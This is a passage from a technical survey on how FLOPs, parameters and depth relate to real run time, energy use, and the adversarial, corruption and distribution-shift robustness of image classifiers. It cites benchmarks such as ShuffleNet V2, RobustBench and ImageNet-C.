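| EfficientNet-B0 | 224 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 3,702 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 2,537 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 380 | 19.0 | 4.2 | 561 |
| ViT-B | 224 | 86.6 | 17.6 | 771 |

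ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 use almost the same amount of arithmetic, but ResNet-50 processes 4.5 times as many images per second. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B3 match in both parameters and multiply-adds, but ResNet-18 is more than seven times as fast. ResNet-34 is faster than EfficientNet-B0 even though it uses nine times as much arithmetic.

Lavin (2024), in *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks*, connects operations and time with a simple formula:

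$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{peak FLOPS} \times \text{computational efficiency}},$$

where computational efficiency is the share of the chip's peak speed that the network and its software actually reach. Lavin ran Nvidia's A5000 at a setting with a peak of 76.7 trillion FLOPS. A network that needs 7.67 billion FLOPs per image would take 0.1 ms at that peak, 0.29 ms at 35% efficiency and 2 ms at 5%.

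In Lavin's tests, EfficientNets reached between 5% and 8% efficiency, and ConvNeXts reached at most 35%. EfficientNet needs fewer operations than ConvNeXt for the same accuracy, but ConvNeXt was faster because its higher efficiency outweighed its extra operations.

### Moving data

Much of the lost efficiency comes from memory access. A chip has to fetch the weights and inputs before it can multiply them, and store the outputs afterwards. When a layer does little arithmetic on each number, the arithmetic units are idle while the data moves.

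Lavin measures this by the number of FLOPs a layer performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. For a large batch, 16-bit numbers, and $C$ input and $C$ output channels, the ratio is roughly $k^2C/2$ for a standard convolution, $C/2$ for a 1 × 1 convolution and $k^2/2$ for a depthwise one. With 256 channels and 3 × 3 kernels, the ratios are 1152, 128 and 4.5 FLOPs per byte. On a chip that can perform 100 FLOPs in the time it takes to move one byte, the depthwise layer could reach at most 4.5% of peak speed, while memory would not limit the other two.

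Depthwise separable convolutions reduce running time by less than they reduce arithmetic, because they read and write more feature values. A separable convolution needs about a ninth of the multiply-adds of a standard 3 × 3 convolution. But on a 14 × 14 grid with 256 channels, the standard convolution reads and writes a total of about 100,000 feature values per image, and the separable version does this twice, once in each of its two layers.

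A network's number of activations, the total size of its layer outputs, reflects part of its running time. A convolution's multiply-adds equal its activations times $k^2 C_{in}$, so the two counts can grow at different rates. A designer can quadruple the multiply-adds of a network of standard convolutions by making it four times as deep, doubling the image's height and width, or doubling the number of channels throughout. The first two changes also quadruple the activations, but the third only doubles them.

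Lavin recounts that Radosavovic and colleagues, who designed RegNet, observed that activations correlate with run time and searched for networks with fewer activations. Lavin also describes a scaling rule by Dollár and colleagues that mostly widens networks, because wider networks do more arithmetic per activation.

### Four guidelines for fast networks

In *ShuffleNet V2*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested design choices one at a time while keeping the FLOPs constant. They built small test networks by repeating one block ten times and ran them on a GTX 1080 Ti and a phone processor, the Snapdragon 810.

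Their first test concerns 1 × 1 convolutions with $c_1$ input and $c_2$ output channels on an $h \times w$ grid. The arithmetic is proportional to $c_1c_2$, but the number of memory accesses is

$$hw(c_1 + c_2) + c_1c_2,$$

which for a given amount of arithmetic is smallest when $c_1 = c_2$. (Ma and colleagues abbreviate memory access cost as MAC, the same letters that others use for a multiply-accumulate.) On a 56 × 56 grid, a layer from 128 channels to 128 needs about 819,000 accesses, and one from 36 to 432 needs about 1.48 million with slightly less arithmetic. The graphics processor ran the balanced network twice as fast. In this test the activations per block also rise by a factor of 1.8, so they follow the slowdown much better than FLOPs, which stay the same.

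The table gives the speed of the fastest and slowest versions in each test, for the smallest networks. The last row compares the same block without and with operations that add little or nothing to standard FLOP counts.

| Test | Faster version | Slower version | Graphics processor (batches per second) | Phone processor (images per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel balance | Equal widths | Widths in the ratio 1:12 | 1,480 → 748 | 76.2 → 57.6 |
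| Grouped convolution | 1 group | 8 groups | 2,451 → 634 | 40.0 → 27.8 |
| Fragmentation | 1 convolution | 4 in parallel | 2,446 → 691 | 40.2 → 35.0 |
| Element-wise operations | No ReLU or shortcut | ReLU and shortcut | 2,842 → 2,427 | 66.3 → 56.7 |

Ma and colleagues derive four guidelines from these results. Designers should keep input and output widths equal, choose the number of groups with care, avoid splitting a block into many small operations, and account for the time element-wise operations take. Grouping allows more channels at the same FLOPs, which can raise accuracy, but the extra channels require moving more data.

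How much splitting a convolution slows a network depends on the machine and the layer. Splitting one convolution into four parallel ones made the graphics processor 3.5 times slower but the phone processor only 13% slower. With 512 channels instead of 128, the graphics processor lost a third of its speed, because each of the four convolutions was then large enough to use more of the processor.

ShuffleNet V2 follows the guidelines. Each basic block passes half of its channels on unchanged and processes the other half with layers of equal width. At 40 million multiply-adds, it was 3.7% more accurate on ImageNet than MobileNetV2, whose inverted bottlenecks have layers of unequal width and use depthwise layers on many channels.

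### Depth and the cost of launching each layer

In standard PyTorch, a program on the main processor launches each operation on the graphics processor in turn, which takes time whether the operation is large or small. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) found in *The Framework Tax* that with small batches these launches can take longer than the arithmetic. When they do, the run time stays flat as the FLOPs grow.

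Fernandez and colleagues' clearest numbers come from BERT, a language model. Doubling the width of its layers roughly quadruples the arithmetic, but the time to process a single text went from 13.6 ms to 13.4 ms. Adding layers did increase the time, because each layer adds operations to launch. They therefore call depth a reasonable proxy for latency when launching operations takes most of the time. ResNet-50's latency also stayed flat as the arithmetic grew, although the flat region ended at a different batch size.

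A layer also can't start until the one before it has finished, however large the batch is, whereas the channels within a layer can be computed in parallel. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer vision transformer with a wider, shallower one that had about the same parameters and FLOPs. The deeper model looked clearly more efficient when they measured parameters or FLOPs, but the advantage largely disappeared when they measured time per image.

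The time spent launching operations matters more on faster hardware. In Fernandez and colleagues' tests, BERT took longer to process a single text on Nvidia's A100 than on the older V100, even though the A100 has 2.75 times the peak speed. Compiling the whole network in advance reduces the number of launches. The differences between software packages mostly vanished at batch sizes above 16, but FLOPs were still a poor predictor of latency because some kinds of operation take longer per FLOP than others.

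### Layers with equal FLOPs and different run times

Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021) timed single layers on a Quadro T2000 laptop graphics processor in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*. Each layer in the table uses 1 × 1 kernels and needs 327.68 million FLOPs, or 163.84 million multiply-adds.

| Grid | Channels in → out | Weights (millions) | Time (ms) |
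|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 12,800 → 12,800 | 163.8 | 6.392 |
| 1 × 2 | 6,400 → 12,800 | 81.9 | 3.224 |
| 2 × 2 | 6,400 → 6,400 | 41.0 | 1.626 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,200 → 3,200 | 10.2 | 0.454 |

The layer on the 4 × 4 grid is 14 times as fast as the one on the 1 × 1 grid. Asperti and colleagues attribute this to parallelism, because a chip can easily apply the same kernel at many positions at once. Memory probably plays a part too. The times in the table are nearly proportional to the number of weights, at about 0.04 ms per million, and a layer on a 1 × 1 grid uses each weight it fetches only once.

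Kernel size had a similar effect. When Asperti and colleagues enlarged the kernels and shrank the grid to keep the FLOPs constant, the time rose steeply, but it stayed roughly constant when they reduced the number of channels instead.

They proposed correcting the FLOPs of a layer by a factor that depends on the number of grid positions $S$ and the kernel width $K$:

$$\alpha = \big(r + \beta\,(1 - r)\big)^{\gamma}, \qquad r = S_K / S.$$

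$S_K$ grows slowly with the kernel width and equals 1 for 1 × 1 kernels. The experimenter finds $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by fitting the formula to measured times on a particular chip. On the T2000, Asperti and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ for 1 × 1 kernels. For a 4 × 4 grid, $r$ is 1/16 and the factor is $(1/16 + 0.02 \times 15/16)^{0.99} \approx 0.083$, which predicts a 12-fold speed-up over a 1 × 1 grid. The measured speed-up was 14-fold.

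Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated the experiments on an RTX 4090, a graphics processor with 16 times as many cores. Run times were about a tenth as long, but layers with equal FLOPs still took very different times, which was the main finding. As before, enlarging the grid added less time than enlarging the kernels.

Barba Roque and Cruz also measured at much finer intervals, and the curves were no longer smooth. As they added output channels to a 3 × 3 layer, the time jumped at 101, 192, 257, 385 and 513 channels. Layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of 4 ran 17–20% faster than their neighbours. In another test, the time for a layer with 150 channels fell by 47% when the kernel grew past a width of 19. Above that width, it was faster than a layer with 100 channels, which needs less than half the arithmetic. They think the likely causes are cache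 sizes and the way Nvidia's software switches between convolution algorithms.

On the new chip, the correction formula came close for the 1 × 1 layers on small grids but underestimated the time in most other tests, with typical errors of up to 82% of the measured range. The errors may come from the formula, which has no term for the number of channels. They may also come from the fitting, because the 2021 paper did not give its software versions or the data behind its fit, and its published code multiplied the predictions by an unexplained constant of 0.0375. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess these details, so they could not separate the two causes.

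### Rankings that depend on the measure

Dehghani and colleagues plotted the ImageNet accuracy of several model families against parameters, FLOPs and throughput. EfficientNets were among the most accurate for a given number of parameters or FLOPs. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small windows of the image, did better when the models were compared by throughput. A paper that reported only one of these measures could therefore call either family more efficient, depending on the measure it chose.

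Language models are a more extreme case. The Universal Transformer uses the same weights in every layer, which lowers its parameter count but not its FLOPs. The Switch Transformer has a huge number of parameters but modest FLOPs, because it sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. Ranking the two by parameters gives the opposite order from ranking them by FLOPs or throughput.

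Matching models on one count does not ensure a fair comparison. If two models have the same number of parameters, one may still need several times as much arithmetic as the other. Matching by FLOPs can mean shrinking a baseline until it is too small to do well. In one comparison that Dehghani and colleagues criticise, the baseline had 6 layers and 20 million parameters, while the proposed model had 40 layers and 425 million parameters.

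They recommend reporting every available measure, plotting accuracy against each one, and limiting claims of efficiency to the hardware and software tested. They consider parameter count the most problematic measure because readers often take it for a model's capacity, which it does not measure when the architecture changes significantly.

### Energy

Energy use depends on run time and the hardware's power draw. In *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026) measured energy use with software that reads the power reported by the hardware. They used an automated search to generate 200 small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with one to six layers, and ran them on an A100.

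| Measure | Correlation with energy use |
|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.12 |
| FLOPs | 0.26 |
| Run time | 0.79 |

Neither count predicted energy use well. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks did not fully use the graphics processor, so it drew power without doing much arithmetic. Larger networks might show a stronger link between the counts and energy use. In a separate test with fully connected networks of up to 30 very wide layers, parameters, FLOPs, run time and energy all grew in proportion to the number of layers.

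They also changed only the stride of a ten-layer convolutional network, from 2 to 7. The FLOPs, run time and energy use all fell, while the parameter count stayed the same. The absolute energy figures can be off by up to 40% because of the measuring software, but comparisons on the same machine are more reliable.

### Where FLOPs remain useful

Among similar networks, FLOPs predict the order of run times. In Wightman and colleagues' measurements, multiply-adds and run time give the same ranking within the ResNets, the RegNetYs, the EfficientNets and the three vision transformers. The time per operation differs between families. The ResNets took between 0.06 and 0.1 ms per billion multiply-adds, and the EfficientNets between 0.4 and 0.7 ms. A designer can therefore time one or two members of a family on the intended hardware and use FLOPs to estimate the rest, as long as the layers are large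 enough to keep the chip busy.

FLOPs also do not depend on hardware, so two laboratories with different machines will get the same count if they follow the same convention. A measured latency is valid only for one combination of chip, software and batch size.

Lavin makes a stronger case for counting operations. A network that runs at 5% of peak speed leaves room for better software, and finding this out requires both its FLOPs and its running time. Lavin wrote programs that compute all the layers of a block together, which keeps intermediate results out of main memory, and designed a network called ConvFirst to suit them. ConvFirst reached 47–55% efficiency and ran about four times as fast as ConvNeXt at the same accuracy, with fewer operations.

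## Parameters, depth, FLOPs and robustness

Robustness is a property of the function that a trained network computes, whereas running time also depends on the chip. Top-1 accuracy measures that function on one fixed set of photographs. To test robustness, researchers change the images in three ways and measure how much accuracy remains. Network size matters more for some of these changes than for others.

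### Three tests of robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes to make the network give a wrong label. Most tests let the attacker change each colour value by at most ε, called an ℓ∞ limit. ε is usually 8/255 (8 of the 255 brightness steps) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after the attack.

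Small changes can add up over many input values. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, has weights that are all 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes each number by 8/255 in the worst direction changes the output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel and the output would typically change by about 0.02.

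Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that takes several small steps, recalculating the worst direction after each one and staying within the limit. AutoAttack combines four attacks and usually fools the network more often than PGD does. Any attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and results from different attacks are not directly comparable.

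Common corruptions are image changes such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression that are not designed to fool the network. Their standard test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images, each at five strengths. For each kind, the tester adds up the network's errors over the five strengths and divides by AlexNet's total. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over the 15 kinds, expressed as a percentage, so a score of 75 means the network makes three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on average.

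New test sets contain different images of the same categories. The toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) uses several, including ImageNet-V2, collected by repeating the original procedure; ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions; ImageNet-Sketch; and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. Researchers measure ordinary accuracy on the new images and compare it with accuracy on the old ones.

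### Adversarial training needs larger networks

In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has altered to fool it. For each batch, the program attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered images. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training takes several times as much computation as usual.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that classifying adversarially perturbed inputs correctly takes more capacity than ordinary classification. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small squares of allowed perturbations around each point. Separating the squares takes a more complicated boundary.

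Madry et al. tested how network size affects robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the network's loss, changing each pixel by at most ε. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.3. They started with a network whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 kernels, and repeatedly doubled its size. When they trained the smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate on unaltered images. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide and again found that size helped. Their robust CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

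Increasing a network's size improves robustness much less without adversarial training. With ordinary training, their main MNIST network had 99.2% accuracy, but a one-step attack reduced it to 6.4%. After adversarial training, the same architecture, with identical parameter count, depth and FLOPs, reached 89.3% against the strongest PGD attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts.

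An earlier ImageNet experiment fits this pattern. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied a network from half to twice its normal size. With adversarial training, larger networks were consistently more robust to one-step attacks and, with some exceptions, to multi-step attacks. Without adversarial training, a middle size was the most robust.

Comparisons among ordinarily trained networks also depend on the attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that larger networks resisted gradient-based attacks better, but not the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation by optimisation. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared networks that label every pixel of an image. The attacks affected a network with 1.5 megabytes of parameters (roughly 0.4 million) about as much as one with 512.6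 megabytes (roughly 128 million). The larger network was more robust to only two attacks, and only when the perturbations were big enough to see.

### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data with a smooth function. The paper measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 1, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1.

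Take $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each and a family of functions with $p$ parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, which is the average squared error that remains even for the best possible prediction. With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2 - \delta$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

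ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ labels usually takes only about $n$ parameters, but with $p = n$ the square root is $\sqrt{d}$. To bring it down to 1, $p$ has to be about $nd$. For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the square root is 28 with 60,000 parameters and 1 with 47 million.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the functions change smoothly with their parameters, whose size may grow only polynomially with $n$ and $d$. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any slowly varying function is close to its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres, and mixtures of such distributions have this property.

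The proof bounds the chance that one function fits random labels, then counts the functions in the family. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1, and consider one function with Lipschitz constant $L$. By isoperimetry, it cannot be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so one of the two shares is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that this function fits all $n$ examples is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$. This chance is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

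The limit on parameter size matters because a single number with enough digits can store a whole dataset. Bubeck and Sellke show that without this limit, the law fails for three-layer networks.

Applying the law to real images requires guessing their effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so the law gives roughly one to ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The law's estimate overlaps the upper part of this range of 200,000 to three million, while a rule of one parameter per example gives 60,000, which is below the range.

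For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, and suggest that robust networks may not exist yet because current ones are too small. The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. It uses 14 million images, the size of the full ImageNet collection, and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the 200,000 numbers in an image. With the competition's 1.28 million training images and an effective dimension of 40, a published estimate they mention, $nd$ is only 51 million, and many existing networks have more parameters than that.

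The law also relates training error to smoothness in Euclidean distance, while experiments measure accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks. It gives the minimum size a network needs to fit the data smoothly, but a larger network may still be far from smooth. It applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level, so it might not apply to a network whose training is stopped early.

Later work has weakened and extended the result. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general input distributions, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026) recounts that this line of work also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows like $n^{1/d}$ for inputs in a bounded region. With MNIST's 60,000 images and an effective dimension of 15, $n^{1/d}$ is about 2, so this bound rules out very little. Other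 researchers have proved versions of the original law for common classification losses.

### Width and perturbation stability

The law limits how smooth a function of a given size can be, but training may find a much less smooth one. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies how width affects the function that adversarial training finds. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and whose label no allowed perturbation changes. The paper uses "perturbation stability" for the share of images whose label no allowed perturbation changes, whether or not the label is correct, so a network that gives every image the same label has perfect stability.

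They trained WideResNets with 34 layers on CIFAR-10 using TRADES, an adversarial training method that minimises

$$\text{error on clean images} + \lambda \times \text{change in predictions under attack}.$$

The table gives results at λ = 6, the value used in earlier work, and at the best of six λ values for each width. The attack is 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and the parameter counts come from the layer formulas.

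| Width factor | Parameters (millions) | Stability, λ = 6 (%) | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 (%) | Best λ | Robust accuracy, best λ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 69.3 | 47.8 | 9 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 12 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 46.2 | 67.3 | 54.2 | 18 | 56.4 |

At λ = 6, the widest network had four times as many parameters as the middle one but was no more robust. Wider networks classified clean images better but were less stable. When λ was tuned for each width, robustness rose with width, though quadrupling the parameters added only 0.8 points. Earlier researchers had tuned λ on small networks to save time and reused the value on large ones, which understated how robust the large ones could be.

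Wu, Chen and colleagues also proved that, for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, a bound on the local Lipschitz constant grows with the square root of the width. This does not contradict Bubeck and Sellke, because a larger family of networks can contain smoother functions even if ordinary training moves towards rougher ones.

Training data made a larger difference than width. Wu, Chen and colleagues reached 54.7% accuracy against AutoAttack with WRN-34-10, the widest network in the table, using a method that adjusts λ automatically. WRN-28-10, a slightly shallower network of the same width, reached 60.0% with extra unlabelled images. Doubling its width while keeping the extra images added only another 1.8 points.

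### Robustness after shrinking the last stage

A WideResNet for CIFAR-10 has three stages, and most of its parameters are in the last. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 residual blocks, trained all 125 combinations adversarially, and tested them with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and robustness varied by up to 6 points among networks with about 20 million. The standard WRN-34-10, with five blocks per stage, ranked 45th. The top five all had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

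Narrowing the last stage worked as well as removing blocks from it. Reducing its width factor from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from about 52% to 55% and cut the parameters from 46.2 million to 17.1 million. Multiply-adds, calculated from the layer formulas, fell much less, from 6.7 to 4.8 billion, because the last stage has the smallest grid. Removing the stage altogether lowered robust accuracy to about 2 points below the standard network's, and shrinking either of the earlier stages also lowered it.

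Once Huang and colleagues had fixed these proportions, size predicted robustness again. They multiplied all three widths by the same factor.

| Scaling factor | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 80.6 | 50.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.27 | 84.3 | 54.1 |
| 1 | 17.05 | 87.0 | 55.0 |
| 1.5 | 38.33 | 87.7 | 55.3 |
| 2 | 68.12 | 88.1 | 55.4 |

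The network with 4.27 million parameters was more robust than the standard WRN-34-10, which has eleven times as many. Within the family, the last fourfold increase in parameters added 0.4 points.

To compare designs at similar size, Huang and colleagues matched their largest reshaped network, with 68.1 million parameters, to a conventional WRN-34-12 with 66.5 million. Against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the reshaped network scored 50.0% and the conventional one 49.2% with standard adversarial training, and 53.5% and 51.8% with TRADES. With 500,000 extra training images, the gap fell to 0.6 points, and both networks scored about 61%. Some of the reshaped network's gain may come from extra computation. Calculated from the layer formulas, it uses 19.1 billion multiply-adds and the conventional network 9.6 billion, because weights moved from the last stage to earlier ones are applied at more positions.

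Huang and colleagues explain the effect of the last stage with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The bound is a product over layers, so it rises with width and grows exponentially with depth. It assumes random weights and cannot explain why the position of the layers matters. In their measurements, narrowing the last stage lowered the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, while narrowing the first stage lowered it only within that stage.

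Other studies hold FLOPs constant instead. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same FLOPs. Networks built with this rule and a redesigned block reached 63.7% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 500,000 additional images. Ordinary training showed the opposite pattern, with wide networks of 14 to 38 layers outperforming a 1001-layer network that needed similar computation. Whether depth or width is better therefore depends on the purpose, even at equal FLOPs.

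*Robust Principles* (2023) argues that a ratio found on three-stage CIFAR-10 networks does not directly apply to the four-stage networks common on ImageNet. It also finds that a residual form of squeeze-and-excitation, which earlier work recommended for robustness, is unnecessary.

### Scaling up adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with both network size and data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from image generators. For data of a given quality, the loss under attack followed

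$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. More parameters shrink only the first term, so a large network trained on too few images wastes computation. The training FLOPs were about 7,822 × $N$ × $D$. With high-quality images, the best use of a hundred times the training budget is about 9 times the parameters and 11 times the images.

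By this standard, the previous record holder was too large. WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, had reached 70.69% accuracy against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. With the same training budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, on more images and reached 71.59%. *Robust Principles* had redesigned the architecture of WRN-70-16 and gained less, reaching 71.07%.

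Vision transformers have since reached similar levels. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained them on CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic images. The next table compares the networks most robust to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The 2 in ViT-B/2 means patches of 2 × 2 pixels. Where a paper gives no parameter or operation count, the figure is calculated from the layer formulas.

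| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 70.69 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | 11.5 | 71.59 |
| ViT-B/2, 2,000 passes | 85 | 21.9 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2, 6,000 passes | 85 | 21.9 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2, 2,000 passes | 303 | 78 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2, 10,000 passes | 303 | 78 | 74.97 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 53.3 | 73.71 |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 366 | 53.3 | 75.28 |

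The three most robust entries are all large networks, so size does help in reaching the highest robustness. But tripling the training of ViT-B/2 improved robustness more than switching to a network with 3.6 times the parameters. Training WRN-94-16 took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly 500 times as many as training ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs.

The last row's gain needed no further training of the weights. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator before every activation function in a trained network. The operator replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could use.

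According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the network with 75.28% robust accuracy was still the most robust CIFAR-10 entry in July 2026 on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. It has 93.6% accuracy on clean images, while the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy because they include a term $E$ that neither parameters nor data can reduce. To check this limit, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Average human accuracy would be 90.46% if people would get all the other images right, though this estimate comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the project. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like another class. By the fitted curves, matching human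 performance would take about 10³⁰ training FLOPs.

On ImageNet, the standard perturbation limit is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained networks, tested on the same 1,000 validation images. The multiply-add counts are for the standard architectures at 224 pixels.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy against AutoAttack (%) |
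|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 7.8 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 17.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 34.4 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 34.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Robustness rises with size across most of the table, but the training recipes differ too. ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and weaker augmentation than the other three. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L have almost the same number of parameters and FLOPs, and their robustness differs by 22 images out of 1,000. In Bunzel's survey, a Swin-L with MeanSparse leads RobustBench's ImageNet ranking at 62.12%.

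Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures and found an average loss of 8.5 points. The comparison used PyTorch's first weights, so the gap would be wider for architectures with a newer training recipe.

Resistance to small perturbations does not make a network classify as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images that two of the four networks labelled differently and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50% because the two networks always gave opposite answers, but no network did clearly better than the others, despite their difference in size. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of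 the time. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Noise, blur and other corruptions

When Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019, they measured a network's total errors on corrupted images separately from its relative robustness, which counts only the extra errors that corruption causes, relative to AlexNet's. A more accurate network makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images partly because it makes fewer mistakes on all images. Over the several years from AlexNet to the deeper and more accurate ResNet, total errors on corrupted images fell considerably, but relative robustness hardly changed.

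*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that altered images fool larger networks less often. Averaged over tests that include ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the rate falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by about the same amount. The largest published networks have usually also been trained on the most data, so comparing finished networks cannot fully separate the effects of size and data.

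### Accuracy on new test sets

Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is usually more than ten points lower than on the original validation set, even though its makers tried to repeat the original procedure. The size of the drop is consistent. When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with two recipes each, all four drops were between 11 and 12 points.

Rohan Taori and colleagues examined this regularity in 2020 with 204 ImageNet networks and 213 test conditions. When each network's accuracy on the new images is plotted against its accuracy on the old ones, most points lie close to a single line. The axes need rescaling first, since a gain from 98% to 99% is much harder than one from 50% to 51%. They define effective robustness as a network's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy that the line predicts. A network can therefore do better than other networks on the new images and still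 have no effective robustness, because it was also better on the old ones.

Most of the special training methods tested gave no effective robustness to natural changes in the test set, and robustness to artificial corruptions rarely carried over to these changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied image collections, which helped in several cases but did not close the gap.

John Miller and colleagues extended the finding in 2021 to satellite images, wildlife photographs and other tasks. The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new images held across architectures, training-set sizes and training times. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Where the relationship holds, parameters and FLOPs predict accuracy on new images only as well as they predict ordinary accuracy.

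CLIP models, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned images from the internet, departed most clearly from the line. Without any training on ImageNet's labels, the largest one matched ResNet-101's accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet's validation set. It scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 37.7% for ResNet-101, and 72.3% on ObjectNet, compared with 32.6%.

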